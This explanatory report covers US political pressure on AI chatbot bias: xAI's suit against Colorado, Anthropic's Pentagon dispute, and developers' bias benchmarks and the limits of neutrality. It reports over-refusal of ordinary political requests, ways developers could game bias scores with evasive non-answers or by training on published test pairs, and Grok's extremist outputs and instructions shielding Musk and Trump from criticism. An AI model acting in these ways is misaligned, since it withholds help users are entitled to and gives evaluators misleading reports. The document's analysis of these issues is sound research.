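xAI has used the same constitutional arguments against a law usually associated with the left. On 9 April 2026, it sued over Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which had not yet taken effect. It argued that Colorado was making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026).

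xAI's central claim was that developing a model is an "expressive act". JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company relied on *Moody* and *303 Creative*, and argued that it would have to alter its training data and system prompts to fit the state's views on fairness and race. If a court agreed that this was compelled speech, Colorado would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which means proving that the law served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

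The company also alleged viewpoint discrimination. Colorado's definition of discrimination exempted the use of AI to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Chambers' *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* describes xAI's argument that the state was therefore permitting unequal treatment for purposes it approved of and forbidding it for others. This resembles the complaint about Trump's order. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists further claims, including that the law burdened users' speech and illegally regulated commerce outside Colorado.

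xAI's argument is most persuasive for a general-purpose chatbot such as Grok, if the law would have made the company change answers for everyone because some employers might use the chatbot in hiring. It is much less persuasive for software that ranks job applicants. Governments have long forbidden discriminatory hiring, and an employer doesn't gain a right to discriminate by having a language model do the ranking.

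If xAI won on the "expressive act" theory, its competitors would also benefit. If developing Grok is expression, so is developing ChatGPT, and a state could not easily punish OpenAI for its chatbot's opinion of Trump. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side about two weeks after the suit began. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* says both xAI and the department alleged "state-enforced orthodoxy." But Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes the department's own complaint as an equal-protection claim, which does not depend on whether a model's output is speech.

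The administration had already singled out Colorado's law in a December 2025 executive order, saying the law would make AI "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, according to LexBlog. The order also created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the task force's first visible action was to enter this lawsuit.

Colorado backed down before any court ruled on the arguments. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised in a joint court filing not to enforce the law for now. It attributes the effort to replace the law partly to pressure from the Trump administration. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law that replaces the 2024 law's scheme for "high-risk" systems with transparency and documentation requirements and consumer rights that apply when automated tools materially influence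 important decisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it.

According to LawFuel, xAI's suit remained technically active after Colorado replaced the law it challenged, the pause on enforcement also covered the new law, and Weiser did not intend to enforce the new law until he had finished writing the detailed rules. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the legislature removed many of the disputed provisions, which may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. A court might then dismiss them without deciding whether developing a model is expression.

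### Retaliation for a developer's stated views

The government may not punish a vendor for its opinions, even when it is free to choose whom it buys from. The Supreme Court extended this protection to government contractors in 1996, in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, and Anthropic relied on the same principle in its dispute with the Pentagon. That dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, not over political double standards.

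In February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Anthropic sued in California and asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review a designation made under a separate law.

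Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She held that the company's public comments on AI safety were protected speech and a substantial reason for the penalties. A Pentagon memo had justified the designation partly by Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same penalties without those comments, and Lin found that it had not done so. She noted that officials had praised Claude for two years while the same kinds of limits were in force.

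The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. But a permanent ban across the government and a boycott by contractors went far beyond ending a contract, so she treated them as an exercise of the state's power over the public rather than a customer's decision. She did not rule on Anthropic's separate claim of viewpoint discrimination. *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), by EFF, which supported the company in court, notes that she also did not decide whether a developer's choices about how customers may use its technology are speech.

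The D.C. Circuit saw the motive differently when it upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because of its support for regulating AI. The majority agreed that the company's advocacy was protected. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being designated a security threat.

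On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

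Neither ruling would protect the contract of a vendor that refused a valid neutrality clause. A vendor that accepted the clause but criticised it in public would have a First Amendment claim if an agency ended its contract because of the criticism. The vendor would need evidence of that motive, and few officials are likely to state it as openly as Trump and Hegseth did.

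## What developers changed

Developers fixed several of the best-known cases of political bias before any official had complained about them. After Trump signed Executive Order 14319 in July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed tests of political bias, and Meta took on a conservative activist as an adviser. The companies report improved scores, but outside tests support only some of the improvement. Government pressure is one of several plausible reasons for the improvement.

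### Changes before and after the executive order

| Date | Change | Official pressure |
|---|---|---|
| February–May 2023 | OpenAI explains how its reviewers rate answers, and ChatGPT starts writing the Trump poem | No known official demand |
| 22 February 2024 | Google stops Gemini's pictures of people | **Change came first.** Montana wrote six days later |
| 3 September 2024 | Amazon blocks Alexa's answer about Harris | **Change came first.** Senator Graham wrote the next day |
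| February 2025 | Anthropic starts reporting political bias results for its new models | **Change came first**, five months before the order |
| April 2025 | Meta reports fewer and more equal refusals in Llama 4 | **Change came first**, three months before the order, though after Jim Jordan's letters |
| 6 July 2025 | xAI tells Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims | **Change came first**, 17 days before the order |
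| August 2025 | Meta makes Robby Starbuck an adviser on bias | About two weeks after the order |
| 9 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its test of political bias | 11 weeks after the order |
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic publishes its paired-prompt test and describes new instructions for Claude | 16 weeks after the order, four weeks before the budget office's guidance |

A change made before a demand can't be a response to it, but it could still be a response to politics more generally. Trump was back in office by the time Anthropic and Meta published their figures in early 2025, and companies could guess what he might want.

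Some of the work began earlier. In December 2023, two months before the controversy over Gemini's images, Google announced that its chatbot, then called Bard, would stop answering many questions about elections. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) dates the company's training for even-handedness to early 2024. This training gives Claude a higher reward for answers that fit short descriptions of its intended character, one of which is that nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic published these descriptions only in November 2025, so the early date depends on the company's own account.

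In February 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The revision included a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which ChatGPT should be objective by default.

### Meta's figures for Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4, it blamed the left lean of leading models on the text available on the internet. It reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2%, and that "unequal response refusals" were below 1%. Meta also said that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok.

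Meta's announcement does not include the questions, their number, the grader or a definition of "unequal". If the term means pairs in which the model refuses exactly one request, part of the improvement follows from refusing less. Each pair has two requests, and each refusal can make at most one pair unequal, so a model that refuses 7% of requests can have one-sided refusals in up to 14% of pairs, while a model that refuses 2% can have them in at most 4%. A developer could lower the share of unequal pairs by making its model answer almost everything, even if the answers favoured one side as much as before.

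A model can also avoid refusing by replying with a few empty sentences. Unless the grader counts these as refusals, the developer's score improves even though the user gets no more help than from a refusal.

Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, said in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) that refusals are an important part of making a model usable for many people, and that he didn't know why Meta would advertise having fewer. 404 Media's *Facebook pushes its Llama 4 AI model to the right* criticized Meta for focusing on left-leaning bias when a large body of research has found that AI systems discriminate against minorities. Grok was also an odd standard for neutrality, since American readers rated xAI's models the second most slanted of eight companies' in ratings collected that spring.

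### OpenAI's political bias score

OpenAI's test is much better documented. The company wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal version to an equally charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal question is about why America funds "racist border militarization", and the conservative one begins with the claim that the country is being invaded.

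GPT-5 thinking, one of the models being tested, graded the answers from 0 (best) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without a valid reason. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above 0.

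Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative questions did. An angry progressive and an angry conservative would both have got an answer, but the progressive's was therefore more likely to favor their side.

A model can score well without being fair in several ways. A refusal counts against the model only if the Model Spec does not justify it, so which refusals count as faults depends partly on OpenAI's own rules. Because GPT-5 thinking grades each answer separately, a model whose small slants all favour Democrats could get the same average score as one whose slants favour each party equally often. GPT-5 thinking may also miss a slant that it shares with the answers it grades.

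OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The share would be higher among political answers alone, because most people ask about other things. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share of ChatGPT responses were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. That is still low, but it could mean up to 100,000 biased answers in every billion responses of all kinds. The published test excluded answers that depend on web search, which has its own ways of selecting sources.

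### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Anthropic compared answers to 1,350 pairs of matched requests on 150 topics. The requests covered nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and questions about evidence. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether either answer was a refusal.

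Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. Anthropic treated these four as roughly equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 66%. Grok 4 refused almost nothing, while Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests, Opus 4.1 refused 5% and Llama 4 refused 9%.

Because a Claude model could be biased when grading Claude, Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as a grader. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. When human graders disagree this often, a difference of two or three points between models is hard to interpret.

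The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked, for instance because it only said that the issue was complex. Claude failed such pairs. If GPT-5, the more lenient grader, were used, a developer could raise its score by training a model to give polite non-answers.

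A high score can also hide a consistent bias against one side. At 95%, nearly 70 of the 1,350 pairs are uneven, and the score does not show which side they disadvantage. Anthropic published the pairs so that others could repeat the test, but developers can also train on them. The test consists of single requests, mostly about American politics, and gives every topic equal weight.

System prompts complicate the comparison between companies, because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic had also just changed Claude's prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude's new instructions were to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in a way that side would accept. Businesses that build products on Claude through its programming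 interface don't have to use these instructions, so the November scores may not apply to those products.

### Newer figures for Claude

Claude's scores changed little at first. *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports April 2026 scores of 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7.

A larger gain in even-handedness came in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of the political requests, down from 5.1%. In a set of 2,700 requests, that is about 57 refusals instead of 138. The gain in even-handedness came mainly from requests for humorous stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user of a position.

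Anthropic's scores for October's models were higher again. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but found no pair count, grader or margin of error for that run.

The drop in political refusals may be part of a more general change. Mythos 5.1 seldom refused harmless requests on any sensitive subject, and it refused none of 300 legitimate requests about elections. It also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. A model that becomes more compliant in general will refuse fewer political requests, even if nobody has worked on political fairness.

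Higher scores on Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives are harder to interpret as progress. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 acknowledged other viewpoints in political discussions much more often than Opus 4.7, and that Fable 5.1 did so more than any other recent Claude model on Claude.ai. Acknowledging other viewpoints helps someone who asks a question about tax policy, but someone who asks for a one-sided speech may get one with caveats, which some researchers would count as a partial refusal.

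### xAI's attempt to correct Grok

xAI changed its chatbot's politics more openly than any other developer. In June 2025 Elon Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it wrote that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. On 6 July xAI added two instructions to Grok's public system prompt. Grok was to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and it was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

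Two days later, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims. In an apology on 12 July, xAI instead blamed an update to the code behind Grok's account on X. It said that for 16 hours the update had given Grok outdated instructions to be blunt, not to fear offending politically correct people, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, which meant that extremist posts could get extremist replies.

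xAI had removed one instruction and blamed others, and outsiders could not rerun the system to find out which had mattered. The company had an interest in presenting the episode as a coding error and not as the result of a political decision. On either account, though, a few sentences of instructions had a large effect that nobody at xAI claimed to have wanted. Google's images had failed in a similar way, when tuning against one kind of bias overshot.

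Grok's instructions had already caused two political scandals that year. In February, users found that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and withdrew the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change and started publishing its system prompts. The February instruction clearly protected particular politicians from criticism without a government order.

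Later measurements of Grok do not show a simple move to the right. When readers rated models released by late summer 2025, they placed Grok furthest left, whereas in a 2026 study it was the only model that didn't lean liberal. Grok scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, but Grok 4.3 scored 53% when Phan and colleagues used the same published requests. Different graders and settings may explain some of the drop, but other companies' models scored far higher in Phan and colleagues' study.

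Musk may not regard that as a failure. In early 2026 he promoted Grok 4.20 as "BASED", slang praise for stating unfashionable opinions without apology. Fox News reported that his example was a question about whether America is on stolen land. Grok answered no, ChatGPT and Claude answered yes, and Gemini called the matter complex. Musk was praising Grok for taking a side, but an answer like Gemini's would score higher on Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives.

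### Meta's settlement with Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist who has campaigned against companies' diversity programmes. In April 2025 he sued Meta for defamation, seeking more than $5 million, because its chatbot had repeatedly produced the claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to Fortune, Starbuck said he was in Tennessee that day, and he learned of the claim when a dealership posted a screenshot of it to attack him. Meta replied that it had already released updates to improve its models.

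Starbuck and Meta settled in August. Duffy, in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*, reports that Starbuck agreed to help Meta reduce "ideological and political bias" and invented facts. He would advise the company's Product Policy team, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. Meta would not disclose any financial terms, whether it was paying him for the advice, or whether it had other advisers like him.

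Starbuck complained about a serious factual error. This was neither a refusal nor clear evidence of slant, since a chatbot can invent a crime for anyone, whatever their politics. Better fact-checking would have addressed his complaint, but the settlement also gave him a role in deciding what counts as political bias.

In a joint statement, Starbuck and Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, credited Meta with "tremendous strides" since it had begun engaging with Starbuck, but they gave no measurements. Meta had published its Llama 4 figures about three weeks before Starbuck sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain those figures.

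An adviser from the right could notice problems that Meta's staff had missed. His appointment does not prove that any answer changed, but if Meta has no equivalent adviser from the left, the right has a direct way to raise complaints that the left lacks. The settlement also fitted a pattern that Duffy describes, in which Meta had, since January, promoted Kaplan, a prominent Republican, put Trump's ally Dana White on its board and ended its partnerships with fact-checkers. The settlement is the strongest evidence here that a developer accommodated one political camp, though it resulted from a lawsuit rather than regulation.

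### Whether outside tests confirm the gains

Llama 4 did worse in outside tests than in Meta's own. Anthropic found that it refused 9% of requests, while Meta had reported below 2%. Anthropic is a competitor and used different questions, so its result doesn't disprove Meta's, but it does show that the low rate did not carry over to another set of political requests. Refusals also explain only part of the unevenness between paired answers. About 34% of pairs were uneven, but with 9% of answers refused, at most 18% of pairs could contain a refusal. In at least 16% of pairs, therefore, the Claude grader must have judged one answer better than the other even though neither was a refusal.

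Research by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues raises a further doubt about Meta's "unequal refusals". They found that Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model in the same family, refused conservative users more often than liberal users who asked the same questions. A test that changes only the political side of the request, and not the user's politics, would not detect this difference.

The same study casts doubt on Claude's 99%. Haiku 5.5 was one of the models with that score, but it too refused conservative users more often. Both results can be correct, because Haiku may help equally with Republican and Democratic speeches but still become more cautious when told that the user is conservative.

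Phan and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 no more than 91% for even-handedness on Anthropic's published requests, compared with the company's figure of 95%. The model's refusal rate was about as low as Anthropic had reported for earlier models. The Stochastic Parrot, a site run largely by software, tested Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on 36 new pairs of requests, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated the responses to 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

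Evidence partly supports OpenAI's 30% improvement. Readers rated its models the most slanted in spring 2025, but by late summer they gave Grok that rating. They still saw OpenAI's models as left-leaning, however, and a company's rank can improve because a competitor gets worse. New versions also don't always improve on earlier ones. Phan and colleagues found GPT-5.2 much less helpful than GPT-5 on political requests.

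These gains may not extend beyond American parties, since the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that major models were less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression.

### Why the companies made the changes

Both companies gave reasons that concern their customers. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT only works as a tool for learning if people trust it to be objective, and Anthropic wrote that it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. Neither company's autumn 2025 post mentions Trump's order. The omission is only weak evidence that the order had no influence, since few companies would want to present a product change as obedience to a president.

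Developers have a commercial reason to avoid offending half the country. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. By contrast, the federal contracts priced at a dollar or less mainly brought developers official goodwill and access to government users.

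The work behind OpenAI's October test probably began before the order. OpenAI called the test the result of a "months-long effort" when the order was less than three months old. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design*, which appears to be the July update mentioned in the October post, describes several months of feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. The order may have led OpenAI to finish the work sooner or publish more of it, but only internal records could confirm that.

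Anthropic had also been reporting bias results for months before the order, although it automated and published its test afterwards. By then it had another political reason to publish. On 21 October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly denied that its models were unusually biased, during a dispute with Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks. Anthropic's test may also have influenced the government. Four weeks after Anthropic released its prompt pairs, the White House budget office suggested the same kind of test in its guidance to agencies. Researchers had used such pairs for years, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

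The owner's complaints are enough to explain xAI's changes. Meta is the hardest case because its leadership was moving to the right while Trump was returning to power, but it also had ordinary commercial reasons to want a chatbot that refuses less. Its Llama 4 figures fit both motives equally well.

Tracking developers with no hope of American federal contracts, such as China's DeepSeek, could help separate these causes. If their models had become more even-handed about Republicans and Democrats at the same pace as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, better training methods or competition for users would be a more likely cause than the order. In Phan and colleagues' 2026 test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused more political requests than GPT-5.5. One would expect that difference if federal pressure had worked, but a single measurement can't show whether the gap opened after July 2025 or already existed.

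## Whether a neutrality rule can itself be neutral

Before OpenAI and Anthropic could score their chatbots for political bias, each company had to decide how a neutral chatbot would behave. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no such decision is neutral. If they are right, a government that demands neutrality is also choosing one version of it. Some versions are still fairer than others, and parts of the federal rules would suit either party.

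### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that a chatbot can't avoid taking positions. If it treats opposing views with tolerance and civility, it endorses tolerance and civility over other values. A moderate answer takes a political position too. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger.

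A neutrality rule faces technical obstacles. Training text and human raters carry biases, and even a model that is neutral on average can give a biased answer by chance. Neutrality is also hard to verify, since nobody can fully trace an answer's political effects or see a developer's intentions.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) connects this argument to the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible because institutions such as schools influence which views flourish. The federal neutrality principle mixes aim and effect, since it forbids intentional bias but also requires a neutral tool.

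The argument that neutrality is impossible is stronger for slant than for refusals. There may be no neutral answer to whether abortion should be legal, but a chatbot can give the same help to a user who wants a poem for Trump and one who wants a poem for Biden without settling such questions. People can still disagree about which requests are equivalent, but that is a smaller problem than finding the political centre.

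### Eight approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and describe eight ways developers can still approximate it. They judge each by its usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and respect for the user's control, and find that none does well on all five.

| Technique | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
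| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | The chatbot gives related information instead of an answer | The reply can confuse the user or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The chatbot presents every reasonable view | Answers grow long, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | The chatbot takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The answer can still sway the reader |
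| Uniform neutrality | The chatbot treats all users and comparable topics alike | It can't tailor answers to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | The chatbot mirrors the user's own politics | It can reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots with different leanings | Users may not know the leanings, and some chatbots may spread misinformation |

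Refusal is fair only if the chatbot applies it to everyone. Fisher and colleagues warn that refusing only one side's political requests can bias the whole system, even though each refusal looks neutral by itself.

Avoiding a question can be biased in less obvious ways. Suppose a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools. A chatbot that replies with the ages of schoolchildren avoids the question but doesn't help. If it replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take that as an endorsement.

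Reflective neutrality conflicts with uniform neutrality. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, GPT-5.5 moved towards both liberals and conservatives. It was neutral in the reflective sense because it gave each side equal sympathy, but it failed the uniform version because it answered the same question differently. An agency that asks only for a neutral tool has not told the vendor which kind of neutrality it wants.

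The federal order's disclosure option is closest to system transparency, which Fisher and colleagues rate lower on fairness because it leaves the bias in place.

### Three ways to close the same gap

Closing a refusal gap also requires a choice, although the gap looks more objective than a score for slant. Suppose a chatbot refuses 30% of one side's requests and 10% of the other's, a gap of 20 percentage points. The developer could close it by refusing 30% of both sides' requests, 10% of both, or none.

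These options have very different consequences. Suppose 50 requests from each side deserve refusal, such as requests for a threat against an official, and the chatbot refuses those before any others.

| Refusal rates | Gap | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% (now) | 20 points | 300 | 0 |
| 30% for both | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 10% for both | 0 | 100 | 0 |
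| 0% for both | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Refusing 30% of both sides' requests closes the gap by making the chatbot worse for 200 people, without improving it for anyone. The best rate in this example is 5%, but the gap can't be used to find it, because the gap is zero whenever the two rates are equal. To find the best rate, someone must decide which requests should be refused, and that is often a political question. For example, one person may see a harsh essay about a religion as hatred, while another sees it as legitimate criticism.

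Equal refusal rates may not be the right target. If 8% of one side's requests and 3% of the other's should be refused, a chatbot that made no mistakes would have a gap of 5 percentage points. The developer could close it only by refusing some legitimate requests or granting some harmful ones. Requiring equal rates means assuming that both sides ask for harmful things equally often, which nobody has shown.

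### When one request rests on a false claim

Trump lost the 2020 election, so an accurate chatbot would answer the request "Explain how Joe Biden won the 2020 election" and correct the request "Explain how Donald Trump won the 2020 election". The two requests look like an ideal matched pair because only the name differs, and a tester who counts corrections as refusals would record a one-sided refusal.

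If users ask a chatbot how Trump won the 2020 election and how Biden won it, the chatbot can treat the requests alike only by inventing a victory for Trump, withholding the true account of Biden's, or presenting the result as disputed. Answering accurately would instead disadvantage Democrats if the requests asked how Trump and Hillary Clinton each won in 2016.

A test with equal numbers of false claims on each side would not penalise an accurate chatbot overall, but real requests may be less balanced. If 8% of one side's requests and 3% of the other's rested on false claims, a chatbot that corrected every false claim and granted all other requests would show a gap of 5 percentage points between the sides without favouring either. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a strict balance could introduce misinformation.

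Some researchers think many complaints about "woke" chatbots arise because the models reject false claims. According to Michigan Public (2025), most of the examples that a researcher named Ringer had seen conservatives cite involved models "refusing to confirm conspiracy theories or racist claims". Okolo, of the Brookings Institution, added that some people regard basic scientific facts as left-leaning. But this doesn't explain the best-documented cases, ChatGPT's refusal to praise Trump and Alexa's refusal to give reasons to vote for him, which had nothing to do with false claims.

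Developers can also go too far towards balance. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave StateScoop the example of a model that gives equal weight to the facts about the Apollo 11 moon landing and the theory that it was staged. Fisher and colleagues found a milder case when they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%, although the researchers thought these questions called for direct answers.

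Distinguishing requests for persuasive speeches from requests for facts removes much of the conflict between neutrality and truth-seeking. A chatbot can help both sides write speeches and still correct false claims when someone asks what happened. The federal order partly reflects this distinction, because its truth-seeking principle covers requests for "factual information or analysis". But the order doesn't rank truth-seeking above neutrality for cases where the two conflict.

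Treating users alike also doesn't require treating every claim as equally true. Timoneda found that five of his six chatbots kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whatever the user's politics. The exception was Grok, which accommodated climate sceptics the most.

### Whether the federal principles favour one side

In an article reprinted by Jewish World Review, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the order is not neutral because it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. The order's opening section lists "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. Anex-Ries similarly saw an inconsistency in Idaho's bill, which demanded neutrality while naming unwelcome ideas.

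The way the order was written supports the charge. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that when officials asked him to define "woke", he sent them to Chris Rufo, a conservative strategist who campaigns against DEI. The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025) quotes Rufo as saying he also helped "identify DEI ideologies within the operating constitutions of these systems". Nobody has reported a comparable role for someone concerned about right-wing bias.

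Defenders reply that the order corrects a lean that already exists. Some evidence supports this, since American readers of both parties judged most models' answers to be left-leaning in early 2025. The order also lets developers build in a judgement that the user asks for or can easily learn about. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told The Star that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" as long as the developer discloses it, which he called "pretty light touch".

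Chilson is largely right about the text. The list of concepts appears in the order's statement of purpose, while the binding principle forbids manipulating answers in favour of a dogma. A chatbot that explains systemic racism to someone who asks about it does not obviously break that rule. Jain suspected that officials would call any information about transgender care "woke". His fear is more plausible as a prediction of officials' behaviour than as a reading of the order, because the truth-seeking principle would protect accurate information on the subject.

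The argument that naming DEI corrects a lean is weaker, because if models do lean left, a rule against bias in any direction would mostly catch left-leaning answers anyway. Naming DEI as an example also lets vendors infer which answers are likely to get them into trouble, though a defender could say that vendors need an example and that Gemini's images provided a real one.

The order's wording can be tested like a chatbot, by switching the political side. Suppose a Democratic president ordered agencies to reject models that manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as Christian nationalism". The words "such as" would still let officials act against left-wing dogmas, but Republicans would reasonably doubt that officials would do so. Trump's order gives Democrats the same reason for doubt. The White House budget office's guidance does better because Vought left out "such as DEI".

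### What would survive a change of party

A rule is less likely to impose one party's views if the other party could apply it without changing the wording. The table applies this test to Trump's order and Vought's guidance. The last two columns are judgements about a future Democratic administration.

| Part of the rules | Could Democrats keep the wording? | What might change in practice |
|---|---|---|
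| Truthful answers that acknowledge uncertainty | Yes | Which claims officials treat as settled |
| "Neutral, nonpartisan tools" | Yes | Which answers officials call partisan |
| DEI as the example of a dogma | No | They would drop or replace it |
| Exception for judgements that users ask for | Yes | Little |
| Disclosure of system prompts and bias tests | Yes | Little |
| Prompt-pair tests | Yes | The choice of pairs |

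The disclosure rules would change least because they require little political judgement. The meaning of the two principles could change even if their wording stayed the same. R Street, a libertarian think tank, predicted that definitions would shift between administrations as each party targeted different speech.

The Biden and Trump administrations have disagreed about what counts as bias in AI. Under President Biden, the White House's blueprint for AI called for "proactive equity assessments" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Brookings describes President Trump's view as the inverse, since he treats that concern with equity as the source of the bias.

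Under one of Vought's disclosure items, an agency may ask a vendor about changes made to comply with rules from any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". Read literally, that covers Colorado as well as China, so a vendor could have to disclose how it adapted a model to a state's discrimination law but not how it adapted the same model to please the White House. Deleting the exception would make the item more neutral and help outsiders detect federal pressure.

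Vought's guidance will lapse more than a year before the next presidential term begins unless the budget office extends it. The order, including its reference to DEI, would remain.

### China's direct rules on content

Jim Secreto, a former Biden official, told The Star that Trump's order resembles China's approach in using state power against disfavoured views, though by a "softer but still coercive route". The two differ greatly in law, and Chilson called the order the "exact opposite" of the Chinese requirement.

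China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whether or not the state buys them. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and exclude prohibited content, such as material that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The government can suspend a service that refuses to correct violations. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

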